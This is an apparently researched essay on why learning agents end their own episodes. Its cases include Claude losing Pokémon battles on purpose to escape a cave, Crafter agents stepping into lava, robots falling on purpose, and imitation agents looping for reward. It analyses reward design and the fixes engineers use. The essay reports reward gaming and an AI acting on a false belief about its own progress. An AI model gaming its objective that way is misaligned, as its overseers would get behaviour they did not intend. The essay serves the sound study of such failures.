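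Claude spent a long time wandering through Mt. Moon, a cave between the player and the next city. After an ordinary blackout, it woke up at a Pokémon Center and wrongly concluded that it had reached the far side of the cave. It recorded the cave as cleared, and a separate module meant to catch mistakes reinforced the error. From then on, whenever Claude found itself in the cave, it tried to make its whole team faint. It wrote a strategy document for doing this, lost deliberately at least eight times in a row, and at one point in its reasoning called losing a battle "my best option now". Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*, based on an interview with the project's lead developer, also reports that Claude intentionally made its team faint to escape the cave and then wrongly believed it had got through.

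In its written reasoning, Claude described losing as a way to travel, so its intention is clearer than in the Atari cases. But the replay rule does not explain its behavior, because Claude was not collecting points or learning from a reward as it played. It expected losing to take it somewhere useful, but each blackout returned it to the near side of the cave. It took waking up at the Pokémon Center as confirmation that the plan had worked. An agent trained with a reward for reaching the next city would have earned nothing from these losses, so training would not have reinforced them. Claude eventually got through Mt. Moon after a little under three days.

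## Why do game agents quit when living on costs more than it pays?

In Road Runner and Q*bert, agents benefited from dying because points earned afterwards still counted. Agents have also learned to die even when death ended their scoring, because staying alive would have lost them points. The most complete evidence comes from Crafter, where the agent that Naderi and colleagues trained ended most of its episodes by walking into lava.

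### The price of staying alive in Crafter

Naderi and colleagues used Craftax-Classic, a version of Crafter rebuilt to run faster. In each episode the agent explores a new map, gathers materials, makes tools and fights zombies and skeletons. The game has 22 achievements, from collecting wood to mining a diamond, and the agent earns 1 point the first time it completes each one in an episode. Its score also rises by 0.1 for each health point it recovers and falls by 0.1 for each one it loses.

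Health runs from 0 to 9. It falls slowly once the agent runs out of food, water or energy, and recovers while the agent has all three. The episode ends when health reaches 0. An agent that starves from full health therefore loses 0.9 points before it dies, while one that steps into lava dies immediately without losing any points.

Each achievement gives a reward only once, so the agent has less reward left to collect as an episode goes on. The training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains the policy alongside a second network, the critic, which estimates the value of each state. The critic's estimates started high, fell quickly and then stayed near 0. In one episode, the agent had almost everything except the diamond by step 300, and the estimate remained very low until the agent found a diamond at step 610.

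Suppose the agent has full health and has completed all 22 achievements. It can earn more only by recovering health, and to do that it must first lose some. If it loses a point of health on step D and recovers it on a later step U, the two changes are together worth

−0.1γᴰ⁻¹ + 0.1γᵁ⁻¹

The discount factor in this experiment was 0.99, so losing 0.1 reward now and recovering it ten steps later is worth −0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99¹⁰, or about −0.01. Without discounting, the loss and the recovery would cancel. Lava carries no penalty, so even this small deficit makes lava the better choice.

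Starving brings a much larger penalty. If the agent lost one point of health now and another every ten steps (an invented rate), dying this way would have a value of about −0.62. Hunger and thirst carry no penalty until health starts to fall, so an agent with nothing left to collect could let its supplies run down and step into the lava just before its health began to drop.

### How the episodes ended

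Naderi and colleagues saved a copy of the agent after 10 billion steps of training and ran it, without further learning, for 10,000 new episodes. Half the episodes lasted 632 steps or fewer, and only five reached the 10,000-step limit. Overall, 69.0% of the episodes ended in lava. The share was 78.0% when the agent had collected the diamond and 64.2% when it had not.

Just before the agent entered the lava, at least one of its food, water and energy levels was at two or below in 99.2% of cases, yet it still had full health in 57.2%. This is close to the pattern the rewards favour. Clumsiness is a poor explanation, because the agent drank water and ate a cow in practically every episode, so it could refill its supplies. Accidental falls should also happen when supplies are high. They would match the 99.2% only if the agent was almost always close to running out of something, and Naderi and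 colleagues do not report how often its supplies were that low at other moments.

The difference between 78.0% and 64.2% is weaker evidence. An agent with the diamond has less to gain by continuing, so it should quit more often, but searching for a diamond also takes it into caves, where it may be closer to lava. The agent usually quit before it had completed everything. It found a diamond in only 35.0% of episodes, so about 60% of its deaths in lava happened before it had one.

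The critic gave a negative value to 71.84% of the states immediately before lava entry, which Naderi and colleagues take as a sign that the agent expected its health to decline. This figure is hard to interpret on its own because the correct value of the state before lava entry is 0 if the policy is certain to step in. A slightly negative estimate could reflect some chance that the agent stays out of the lava and loses health, or it could be a small error by the critic. Since the estimates were near 0 for much of a typical episode, their size would be more informative than their sign.

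### A penalty for dying

The second agent Naderi and colleagues trained lost 2 points for any death but nothing for reaching the time limit. The other rewards and the game's rules stayed the same. This agent did not seek out lava, and it succeeded more often at the two hardest achievements, collecting a diamond and eating a ripe plant.

The penalty applied equally to starvation, so without discounting, dying in lava still lost fewer points than starving. But the penalty gave the agent a reason to delay death, because discounting shrinks later losses. At the invented rate of one point of health every ten steps, an agent that starves from full health dies 80 steps later, when a loss of 2 points counts for only about 0.9. With the lost health included, its total is about −1.5, compared with −2 for stepping into the lava at once. An agent that keeps eating and drinking does better still, because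 it can delay the penalty further or avoid it by reaching the time limit.

The comparison includes only one agent for each version of the reward, and both were trained with the same random seed, the number that fixes the chance events in training. The 10,000 test episodes measure one trained network precisely, but another training run might have produced an agent that behaves differently.

The two agents also followed different training schedules. Both had trained for about 10 billion steps when they were compared, but the first was a tenth of the way through a run of 100 billion. PPO's learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the policy, fell during each run. The first agent's had fallen by only about a tenth, while the second's was almost zero. Small updates at the end of training often help a policy settle, so the schedule may explain part of the improvement on the hard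 achievements. It is less likely to explain why the agent stopped walking into lava.

Park, Cho and Ahn (2025) found much the same effect in *CrafterDojo*, for which they needed skilled agents to generate demonstrations of play in Craftax-Classic. Without a penalty for dying, their agent ended its episodes early once it had no further achievements to unlock. With a 10-point penalty, it lived longer and scored higher. Their agents had a form of memory, which the agent of Naderi and colleagues lacked, so the behavior is not limited to agents without memory. However, Park and colleagues do not describe how the agent died, and their error bars for episode length show variation between episodes, not between training runs.

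### Was quitting the best policy?

If the agent with the penalty completes more achievements, it very probably also earns more of the original reward, because the penalty added no new way to score and the health rewards can subtract at most 0.9 in total from an agent that starts at full health. That would mean the first agent was quitting even though a better policy existed, at least as measured by the original reward.

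Park and colleagues show how much better a policy can get. They trained two agents with the 10-point penalty, one of which also earned small rewards for gathering items. The agents' demonstrations scored 97.82 out of 100 on Crafter, which combines the success rates for all 22 achievements, and lasted 7,887 steps on average. Park and colleagues write that the agent without a penalty had no further achievements to unlock, but this can only mean none that it had learned to reach, because living longer could not have raised its score if it had completed everything.

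An agent that quits early also misses the experience it needs to improve. Plants ripen slowly and diamonds take time to find, so an agent that usually dies after about 600 steps rarely sees what it could earn after 1,500, and the critic's estimate of the value of continuing stays low. An agent that keeps replaying Level 1 of Road Runner can get stuck in the same way.

The critic's way of judging progress may have made matters worse. The agent had no memory of earlier steps, and the critic relied heavily on the inventory. Naderi and colleagues swapped the inventories between an early and a late scene from the same episode and left everything else in view unchanged. In 89.1% of episodes, the critic gave both scenes a lower value with the late inventory. This is reasonable, because a full inventory usually means that the agent has already earned most of the points. But the inventory does not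 show whether the agent has eaten a plant, so the critic may assign a similarly low value whether or not that point is still available.

Further training appears to have helped even without a penalty. The first agent ate a plant in 20.3% of episodes at 10 billion steps and in 52.8% at 100 billion, while its success with diamonds rose from 30.5% to 41.7%. The percentages at 100 billion steps are all multiples of 1/36, which suggests they come from only about 36 episodes. That is enough to make the improvement with plants convincing, but not the improvement with diamonds. Naderi and colleagues do not report how often the agent still died in lava after 100 billion steps.

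Earlier results suggest that these two achievements are difficult in other runs too. In *Craftax*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) trained a PPO agent with memory ten times, for a billion steps each time. It reliably completed every achievement except the same two, and ate a plant only very rarely. They do not report whether it walked into lava.

Even an agent that has learned well can quit early, because PPO maximised the discounted return. In the episode described above, the diamond at step 610 was 310 steps away at step 300. With γ = 0.99, a point of reward that far ahead adds only about 0.04 to the return, while losing one point of health immediately subtracts 0.1. Giving up the diamond can therefore increase the discounted return even when getting it would clearly raise the final score. A higher success rate for diamonds doesn't show whether the first agent was right to quit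 by this measure. To find out, someone would have to start both agents from the states in which the first one quit and compare their discounted returns under the original rewards.

A perfect player would also have some reason to quit under the original rewards. Once it had all 22 points and full health, it could earn no more than 0 by continuing, and it would also get 0 by walking into the lava. Some of the self-termination is therefore optimal under these rewards. The rest happens because the agent had not learned to reach the achievements still available, or because they were too far ahead to count for much.

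Naderi and colleagues describe the agent's behavior in more human terms. They write that it "chose to take the coward's way out", compare it with successful people who become depressed, and argue that agents need a deeper meaning than the pursuit of reward. The results don't require this interpretation. In 28% of the states just before lava entry, the predicted value was not negative, so the agent was not "depressed" by the researchers' own definition. They also gave the second agent a penalty but no new purpose.

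### A wolf that ran into a rock

In a game that became famous on the Chinese internet, a wolf was supposed to catch sheep but learned to end its life by running into a rock. The wolf gained 10 points for catching a sheep, lost 1 for hitting a rock and lost 0.1 for every second it took, according to *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, an issue of ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing about AI.

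A skilled wolf has no reason to hit the rock. Suppose a wolf loses 3 points in time penalties during a 30-second chase and has probability p of earning 10 points for a catch. Its expected score is 10p − 3, while running straight into the rock scores −1, so chasing is better when p is above 0.2. The length of the chase is invented, but the example shows how hitting the rock can be the better choice for a beginner. Under the same rewards, a wolf that catches its prey even a quarter of the time does better by chasing.

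The reported outcome fits this account. After 20,000 rounds of training, the wolves were getting worse at catching sheep. One of the designers, known as Sdust, said the main problem was too little training, and with more training the wolves eventually learned to catch them. If Sdust is right, the wolves' early policy was a local optimum that they escaped with further training, and the rewards didn't need to change.

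Many online commenters saw their own burnout in the wolf. One compared the wolf to temporary workers who lose their youth with every second, and the sheep to promotions they will never get. The wolf's recovery after more practice is simpler to explain by its improved chances of catching a sheep, though the comparison is easy to understand.

The evidence is second-hand. ChinAI relays a Chinese news article and the designer's remarks in a video, without giving success rates or the number of training runs. The exact rewards make the explanation plausible, but the case is much less well documented than the lava deaths in Crafter.

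### Pac-Man in a trap

A Pac-Man program used in university courses also rushes to its death, although it doesn't use learning. In *Teaching Introductory Artificial Intelligence with Pac-Man*, DeNero and Klein (2010) describe the projects they developed for students at Berkeley. The program comes from a project in which students write code that looks several moves ahead and chooses among the possible outcomes. Reinforcement learning is covered in a separate project.

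Stanford's version of the assignment includes a maze in which ghosts have trapped Pac-Man. Students first try minimax search, which assumes that every ghost will make the move that is worst for Pac-Man. The program heads straight for the nearest ghost. The assignment asks students to explain why, and one answer is the scoring. The game code by DeNero and Klein subtracts points for each move, so if capture is certain, the quickest capture loses the fewest points.

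Students then try expectimax search, which assumes that the ghosts move at random and averages over their possible moves. This program tries to escape and wins about half the time, scoring 531 or 532 when it wins and −502 when it loses, for an average of about 15. Rushing at the ghost saves at most a few points in time penalties. Even a 1% chance of winning would add about 10 points to the expected score, so trying to escape is better unless success is almost impossible.

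The two programs have the same maze and scoring but forecast the ghosts' moves differently. The ghosts in the assignment move at random by default, so the minimax program gives up because its forecast is too pessimistic. Anyone with a working solution to the assignment can reproduce this behaviour with a single command, but it is not self-termination by a trained policy. It still shows that an agent can compare E with C correctly and quit mistakenly because it has underestimated C.

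### An agent that left the room

The least certain case is an anecdote in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018). Irpan's coworker was training an agent to navigate a room, and walking out of bounds ended the episode without a penalty. Inside the room, negative rewards were plentiful and positive ones were too hard to achieve. The agent learned to leave, which guaranteed it 0, rather than stay and risk a negative total.

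The general rule for when an agent does better by ending its episode would predict this, but Irpan does not give the reward values or say how often the agent left. He says that this story and two similar ones are second-hand and that he has not seen videos of any of them, though none sounds implausible to him.

The missing details matter because "too hard to achieve" could mean two things. Even a skilled agent might have lost more points on the way to its target than it gained there, in which case leaving was the best policy. Or the agent might not have found a good route, and would have stayed once it had. Irpan considers the second problem, where agents settle on a poor policy because they have explored too little, much more common in general, but the anecdote about the agent in the room is consistent with either explanation.

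## Why do simulated walkers fall over at once?

A simulated robot can score higher by falling over than by standing up when each step loses points, because the fall ends the episode. Irpan's navigating agent could score higher by leaving the room for much the same reason. Engineers have designed rewards to prevent this since at least 2015, so published papers contain few robots that fall on purpose. Much of the evidence comes instead from engineers' precautions and their reasons for taking them.

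### Why a fall ends the episode

Standard walking tasks end the episode when the robot loses its balance, rather than leaving it on the ground until the time limit. This avoids wasting training time on hopeless gaits and rules out unwanted ways of moving. In *Learning to Walk With Less* (2025), which covers four-legged robots, an episode ends when any part other than a foot touches the ground, partly to stop the policy from exploiting movements that are not upright. In *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion* (2026), a simulated rat's episode ends if its trunk or upper limbs touch the ground or its body tilts by more than 45 degrees, which prevents it from rolling or moving along on its belly.

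If a fall doesn't end the episode, a robot that loses points for effort can lie down and do nothing. Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues (2019) remark in *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* that anyone familiar with humanoid control will know how easily too large an effort penalty produces this behaviour. Ending the episode at the fall stops the robot from resting on the ground, but it also lets the robot stop losing points by falling.

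### What each upright step costs

A typical reward function for walking rewards forward speed and subtracts control penalties, such as one for motor effort. A skilled walker moves fast enough for the speed reward to exceed the penalties, but an untrained one swings its limbs without getting far, so its reward is usually negative.

Suppose a walker early in training gets 0.1 points per step for speed and loses 0.4 to control costs, for a total of −0.3 per step. Its return is −3 if it falls after 10 steps and −300 if it stays up for 1,000, so falling early scores higher. Discounting at γ = 0.99 narrows the gap, to about −2.9 and −30, but doesn't change the order. A survival bonus of 1 per step raises the reward to 0.7 per step, and the returns become 7 and 700. Any bonus above 0.3 per step would make staying up score higher.

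A better walker that earned 0.8 per step for speed, with the same control costs, would gain 0.4 per step, so staying up would raise its score even without a bonus. The beginner may never become that good, because policies that fall sooner score higher and training shifts towards them, which makes falling at once a local optimum.

An untrained biped falls anyway. Its falls are more likely to be deliberate if training makes the episodes shorter, or if the robot stays up once engineers change the reward.

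### A precaution from 2015

In *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015), Schulman, Moritz and colleagues trained a simulated biped and a simulated quadruped to run. At each step, the reward was the robot's forward speed, minus small multiples of its squared joint torques and squared impact forces, plus a constant of 0.2 for the biped or 0.05 for the quadruped. An episode ended when the robot's centre of mass dropped below 0.8 metres for the biped or 0.2 metres for the quadruped, or after 2,000 steps (20 simulated seconds).

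Schulman and colleagues explain that the constant encourages longer episodes, because the squared cost terms might otherwise lead to a policy that ends episodes as quickly as possible. They do not report training a robot without the constant, so this is a prediction. Over a full episode, the biped's constant adds up to 400 points.

In their third task, the biped starts on its back and has to stand up. It loses points for effort and for any difference between the height of its head and 1.5 metres, so its reward is never above zero. They added no constant to this reward. The rule that ends an episode when the agent's height is too low applied only to the two running tasks, so the biped could not end its losses by staying on the ground. It learned to stand up, which makes sense because negative rewards encourage an early ending only if the agent can cause one.

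### A pendulum pushed over the limit

Hämäläinen and colleagues studied the problem in a task so small that they could plot the result of every policy. The agent applies torque to keep a pendulum upright. Its policy has one adjustable number, θ, and the torque is θ times the pendulum's angle from upright. A negative θ pushes the pendulum back towards upright, and a positive θ pushes it further over. The penalty at each step is the square of the angle plus the square of the torque. They averaged the total penalty over 10 episodes with different starting angles.

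When episodes ran to their full length, the best policy had θ at about −0.1, and a false optimum lay near 0, where the pendulum hung straight down and the agent used less torque. Hämäläinen and colleagues then ended the episode whenever the pendulum leaned more than 2 radians, or about 115 degrees. The pendulum could no longer hang down, but a new false optimum appeared at θ = 0.5, where the agent drives the pendulum past the limit to end the episode and avoid all later penalties.

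This policy applies torque to make the pendulum fall faster, so incompetence cannot explain it. With no torque, the pendulum would still fall, but more slowly, and the penalty for leaning would build up in the meantime. A much larger θ would end the episode sooner but use too much torque.

The plot shows where a training method could get stuck, but it doesn't measure how often that happens. A method that improves the policy in small steps could settle at θ = 0.5 if it started nearby. Hämäläinen and colleagues found that a survival bonus or a penalty for ending the episode reduced the problem. Replacing the costs with rewards that shrink towards 0 as the angle and torque grow also removed the false optimum. They suggest such rewards as a good default because they don't require tuning a bonus or a penalty. However, in a related test that searched for a whole sequence of torques, the search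 progressed more slowly with these rewards than with costs.

### A robot that learned to end its episodes

*Fast and Efficient Locomotion via Learned Gait Transitions* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports a walker that did learn to end its episodes early. The walker was a simulated Unitree A1, a 15-kilogram four-legged robot with 12 motors. The early endings occurred with a method tested for comparison, in which a neural network adjusts a built-in rhythmic leg movement. In the paper's own method, a neural network chooses the gait and a conventional controller moves the legs.

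Both methods used CMA-ES, an evolution strategy like the one Chrabaszcz and colleagues used for Atari games, and tried 32 variants of the network in each round. An episode ended early if the robot tipped too far or its body sank too low. The reward for each step was

r = 3 − (speed penalty) − 0.37 × (energy penalty)

The speed penalty is the square of the speed error, with the error measured as a fraction of the desired speed, so a robot that stands still when it should be moving loses 1 point. The energy penalty is the cost of transport, which is the power the motors use divided by the product of the robot's weight and the desired speed. The 3 is a survival bonus, which Yang and colleagues included to keep training from converging on early termination.

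In the comparison method, the robot used so much energy, especially early in training, that its reward was mostly negative despite the bonus. CMA-ES therefore learned to maximise the return by ending each episode early. Even at exactly the desired speed, the reward falls below zero once the cost of transport exceeds 3/0.37, or about 8.1. With Yang and colleagues' own method and the same bonus, the robot had an average cost of transport of 0.84 and so earned about 2.7 points per step.

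Yang and colleagues cut the weight on the energy penalty from 0.37 to 0.037, which raised the break-even cost of transport to about 81 and kept the reward positive. The robot then slowly learned to walk, although it used only three legs and followed the desired speed poorly. This suggests that it had already been able to stay up. The report is brief, though, and omits the returns and episode lengths from before the change, as well as the number of training runs that ended this way.

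Yang and colleagues also used the lower energy weight in a comparison where a network controlled the legs without the built-in rhythm. They added penalties for tilting and for the wrong body height. This robot learned to stand still for the whole episode, so making it worthwhile to stay upright did not teach it to walk.

### Falling forward and standing still

Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, varied the survival bonus for a two-legged simulated walker. They trained it with TD3, an algorithm that learns a policy together with estimates of how much each action is worth. They tried bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 per step, with 10 training runs for each, and left the bonus out of the test scores to make them comparable. The walkers trained with a bonus of 1, the simulator's default, scored far higher than the others. Reda and colleagues associate too small a bonus with falling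 forward and too large a bonus with standing still.

The walkers without a bonus may not have fallen to escape penalties. Forward speed earned reward, and a body moves forward as it falls. Suppose a dive lasts 20 steps and earns an average of 0.5 points per step, for a total of 10. Even with no control penalty, diving would beat standing still, which would earn nothing. The episode would then end as a side effect of the walker collecting reward for speed, as in the "photo finish" dives that Pardo and colleagues saw in Hopper, and the fall would not count as self-termination. But if standing also lost 0.1 points per step, a walker that stood for 1,000 steps would lose 100 points, and avoiding that loss would be a much larger benefit of diving than the 10 points earned from speed.

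The direction of the fall doesn't show whether walkers learned to fall because of the reward for speed or because falling stops their losses. Even if only the losses mattered, a forward fall would bring slightly more reward, because the walker gains speed on the way down. Reda and colleagues do not report how much of the reward during a fall came from speed or how much the walker lost while upright. A more informative experiment would remove the control penalties and train new walkers without a bonus. If they still dived, the reward for speed would be enough to explain the falls. Without such a test, these falls are weak evidence for self-termination.

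The walkers with a bonus of 5 kept their balance but never stepped forward. Suppose walking earns 2 points more per step than standing. With a bonus of 5, a walker that stands for 1,000 steps earns 5,000 points. One that walks earns 7 points per step until it falls, so it must stay up for at least 715 steps to do better than standing. With a bonus of 1, it needs only 334. A larger bonus therefore makes early, unsteady attempts at walking less worthwhile compared with standing.

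Reda and colleagues also trained walkers whose policies set target joint angles instead of torques. These walkers could stand and collect the bonus by holding one fixed set of angles, so training got stuck on standing still more easily. To avoid this, they first trained the walkers from a wider range of starting poses.

### Four ways to make staying up pay

Engineers mainly use four reward changes to keep robots from ending episodes early. The table shows each one applied to the beginner that earns 0.1 points per step for speed and loses 0.4 to control costs. The higher return in each row is in bold.

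| Change to the reward | Fall after 10 steps | Upright for 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | **−3** | −300 |
| Survival bonus of 1 per step | 7 | **700** |
| Fall penalty of 4 | **−7** | −300 |
| Fall penalty of 400 | −403 | **−300** |
| Clipping each step's reward at zero | 0 | 0 |
| Multiplying the speed reward by a factor that shrinks with costs | 0.85 | **85** |

Survival bonuses, which raise the value of continuing, remain common. The simulated rat earns 1 point for every step its episode continues, to discourage early termination. *GeCCo* (2025) trains legged robots to place their feet on chosen points and gives them an alive bonus with a weight of 10. Its penalties for touching the wrong points can become large as soon as the robot receives a new target, so without some positive reward a robot might do better to fall at that moment.

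The bonus works even if the robot also receives it on the step when it falls, because the robot still loses all the bonuses it would have earned afterwards. Ant, a standard four-legged test robot, earns a bonus of 1 even on its final step, according to *SafeExplorer* (2026).

A fall penalty instead lowers the value of ending the episode, so it must exceed the losses the robot avoids by falling. In the table, a penalty of 4 is far below the threshold of 297. At γ = 0.99 the threshold drops to about 30, because most of the losses from staying up lie in the distant future.

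*Memory-Efficient Parallel Policy Learning for Collapse-Reactive Retreat via Hybrid Terrain Modeling* (2026) uses such a penalty for a robot that must back away from collapsing ground. The fall term has a weight of −4 and is scaled to cancel the length of the control step, so each fall subtracts 4 points in total. At γ = 0.99, a penalty of that size would outweigh an endless loss of up to about 0.04 points per step. It would not deter a robot losing much more than that, but the robot also earns rewards for following its commands, and these also favor staying up.

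Clipping replaces any negative total for a step with zero, so staying up can never lose points. This removes the reason to fall but doesn't necessarily give the robot a reason to stay up, since the beginner in the table gets 0 whether it falls or not. Clipping also hides small improvements, because a robot whose penalties slightly exceed its rewards gets the same 0 as one whose penalties far exceed them.

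*Shape Your Body* (2026), which trains one policy for robots of many shapes, deals with the tie by adding a small bonus after the clipping. The reward is

r = max(r̃, 0) + 0.05c

before multiplication by the length of a time step. Here r̃ is the total of the other terms, and c is a number between 0 and 1 that also sets the strength of the penalties. Whenever c is above 0, even a robot whose other rewards have been clipped to zero gains slightly by staying up. A second bonus of the same size sits inside r̃, where it makes clipping a little less frequent.

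Some training software also clips rewards. By default, *legged_robot_config.py*, a settings file in the LeggedGym-Ex library for training legged robots, turns on an option to use only positive rewards and sets the termination penalty to zero. *SafeExplorer* describes a similar setup for the four-legged Unitree Go1 robot, in which the reward cannot fall below zero. Its main experiments leave an optional fall penalty off.

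Multiplication keeps the reward positive without making it flat. Atanassov, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Curriculum-Based Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupedal Jumping*, trained a Go1 to jump with the reward

r = r⁺ × exp(−|r⁻|²/σ)

where r⁺ is the total of the positive terms, r⁻ is the total of the penalties and σ sets how quickly penalties reduce the reward. The exponential factor is 1 when there are no penalties and approaches 0 as they grow. With σ = 1, the beginner's 0.1 for speed becomes about 0.085, so each extra step adds a little. Greater costs would shrink this amount but could not make it negative. The robot can still tell better movement from worse, although the differences become tiny when penalties are large.

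Atanassov and colleagues wanted to prevent a different failure, in which the robot stands still to avoid penalties instead of jumping. But the formula also removes the incentive to end an episode early, because no step can lose points. With this reward and a sequence of increasingly difficult tasks, the physical robot learned to jump 90 centimetres forward.

*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) uses a related method, in which breaking a safety limit raises a termination probability δ and the robot receives only (1 − δ) of the step's reward. If the task earns 1 point and the penalties come to 3, the reward is −2. A violation that raises δ to 0.5 changes this to −1, so the robot loses less by breaking the limit. The paper avoids this by making every reward term non-negative, for example by rewarding low power use instead of penalising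 high power use. A violation can then only reduce the return.

### Where the incentive to stay up comes from

These remedies are necessary because reinforcement learning does not by itself favour long episodes. The algorithm increases the return, and it will shorten episodes if doing so increases the return. CMA-ES, which Yang and colleagues used as a comparison method, did this until they changed the reward.

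*Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026), which trains robots to cross difficult terrain, describes following the commanded velocity and avoiding termination as its policy's two essential objectives, and has a group of reward terms for each. If the algorithm tended to keep episodes going by default, engineers would have less reason to write reward terms for avoiding termination.

Some robots need no survival bonus because the task itself rewards staying up. When the simulated rat has to stand still, it earns a reward between 0 and 1 for holding its normal pose, though engineers chose that reward too. Survival bonuses are popular, but that doesn't prove every robot would fall without one. Engineers often add them as a precaution, and a robot with mostly positive rewards might stay up anyway.

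The incentive to stay upright can also be too strong. *Light-Loco-Parkour* reports that, on stepping stones and balance beams, policies trained from scratch tend to stop in front of an obstacle to avoid falling. The engineers added a bonus for moving at close to the commanded speed. They also changed the termination rule so that a robot tilted by more than 63 degrees has only a 1% chance per step of ending its episode, which gives it about 100 steps on average to recover its balance.

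## Does changing only the reward turn seeking the end into avoiding it?

In simple tasks, changing only the reward can turn an agent that seeks the end of an episode into one that avoids it. The survival bonuses for walkers and the penalty for dying in Crafter also suggest this, but the walkers may have dived forward to gain speed, and the Crafter comparison involved only one agent for each reward. Imitation learning offers cleaner comparisons because researchers have reversed the sign of the reward while keeping the task and the training algorithm the same.

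### Rewards for resembling an expert

In adversarial imitation learning, an agent learns from recordings of an expert instead of from a reward designed for the task. A second neural network, the discriminator, takes a state and an action and estimates the probability D that the pair came from the expert. The agent gets more reward when D is higher, and the two networks are trained together. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) compares three formulas for turning D into a reward. The table shows the reward each formula gives for a single step.

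| Formula | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive: −log(1 − D) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| Negative: log D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 |
| Neutral: log D − log(1 − D) | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |

All three formulas give a higher reward to steps that look more like the expert's. But the positive formula never gives a negative reward, however badly the agent imitates, and the negative formula never gives a positive one. The positive formula should therefore favour long episodes and the negative formula short ones, as with the all-positive and all-negative rewards discussed earlier.

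One might expect the positive formula to lead the agent to the goal anyway, since the expert's steps lead there and pay the most. Jena and colleagues show why it doesn't. Suppose the agent is one step from the goal and a perfect discriminator pays R for an expert action and 0 for any other. Finishing earns R and ends the episode. The agent could instead make a wrong move for 0, make an expert move for R, and repeat this forever, which is worth

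γR + γ³R + γ⁵R + … = γR/(1 − γ²)

The loop's value is more than R whenever γ is above about 0.618, and nearly 50 times R at γ = 0.99. Under the neutral formula, each wrong move earns a reward of −R, so the same loop has a negative value and finishing is better.

### Five small grid tasks

Jena and colleagues trained agents with PPO on five tasks from MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds. In Empty, the agent walks to a goal square. In DoorKey, it must first fetch a key and unlock a door. Reaching the goal is the only way to end either task before the time limit.

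In the other three tasks, the agent can end the episode without succeeding. In GoToDoor, opening any of the four doors ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success. In RedBlueDoors, the agent should open a red door and then a blue one, but opening the blue door ends the episode even if the red one is still closed. In DistShift, the episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or enters lava.

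The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the trained agents completed the task. In the last two rows, the discriminator was untrained and returned 0.5 for every input, so every step gave the same reward.

| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative | 100 | 100 | 93 | 83 | 85 |
| Neutral | 100 | 100 | 97 | 91 | 97 |
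| Always +0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always −0.69 | 100 | 25 | 38 | 0 | 65 |

With the positive formula, the agents almost never finished any of the five tasks, and episodes ran to the time limit. The same algorithm solved Empty and DoorKey every time with the negative formula, so a lack of ability is unlikely to explain the result.

The evidence that negative rewards made agents leave by the wrong exit is weaker for runs in which the discriminator was trained. In the three tasks with other exits, the success rate was 4, 8 and 12 percentage points lower with the negative formula than with the neutral one. Each rate comes from 60 episodes, 20 from each of three training runs, so the gaps are roughly two, five and seven episodes. Episodes in GoToDoor were also shorter with the negative formula, which is consistent with agents sometimes taking the nearest door.

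The constant rewards give a clearer result, because they contain no information about the expert and differ only in sign. With −0.69 per step, agents always reached the goal in Empty, where it was the only exit, and never completed RedBlueDoors, where going straight to the blue door is a quicker exit. In GoToDoor, according to Jena and colleagues, they went to the nearest door, which is red a quarter of the time. The paper's text gives a success rate of 25%, but its table gives 38%. With +0.69 per step, no agent completed any of the tasks.

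These two rows come close to an ideal test, but they give only success rates, not how each episode ended. An agent that failed RedBlueDoors might have opened the blue door at once or never found a door. The 25% success rate in DoorKey suggests that some agents did wander without finding the goal. When every step carries the same penalty, an agent learns nothing about keys and doors until it happens to reach the goal.

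### Putting a value on the ending

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) had already traced the problem to the reward of 0 that follows a terminal state. The paper considered whether a well-trained discriminator would stop looping, using a task with two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal. A looping agent returns to the first state once before finishing. The best discriminator gives almost no reward for the step back, but it still rewards the expert's first step each time the agent repeats it. With the positive formula and γ = 0.99, the direct route has a return of about 1.78 and the loop about 2.44.

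They also trained agents for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with an untrained discriminator and the positive formula. The robot received the same reward on every step and saw no demonstrations, yet it scored around 1,000 points, about a third of the expert's score. Hopper's own scoring gives 1 point for each step the robot stays upright, for up to 1,000 steps, so it could have scored this much just by staying up.

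A positive reward has the opposite effect on a task that the agent should finish quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues used the positive formula to train a simulated robot arm to reach for blocks or push them together. Despite 600 human demonstrations, the arm failed completely. It then learned both tasks with their own method, which lets the discriminator set a reward for having finished as well as for each step. If that reward is rₐ, reaching the end adds

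γrₐ/(1 − γ)

to the return. Designers who add a constant to every step can cancel its effect on episode length with a term of the same form. Here the size of the correction comes from the demonstrations. If the expert ends its episodes, the discriminator learns to pay for ending them.

However, the method treats all endings alike. When Jena and colleagues tested their own version of it, agents succeeded in every episode of Empty but in only 26% of episodes of GoToDoor, about the same as opening a door at random. Their version used a different training algorithm from the original, which may explain some of the failures.

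The neutral formula has a weakness too. At the start of training, the discriminator can easily tell the agent from an expert, so D is low and most rewards are negative. Kostrikov and colleagues write that agents trained with this formula commonly learn to finish episodes early at this stage to avoid further negative rewards. As an agent comes to resemble the expert, its rewards rise and the reason to leave disappears. The incentive can therefore change direction during a single training run even though the formula stays the same.

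### A test with three states

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) is a set of small tasks for finding faults in algorithms that learn from people. Two of them, EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm−, differ only in the sign of the reward. The agent can move back and forth between two states for up to 10 steps, or leave for a third state, which ends the episode. Every state gives a reward of +1 in EarlyTerm+, so it is best to stay, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so it is best to leave.

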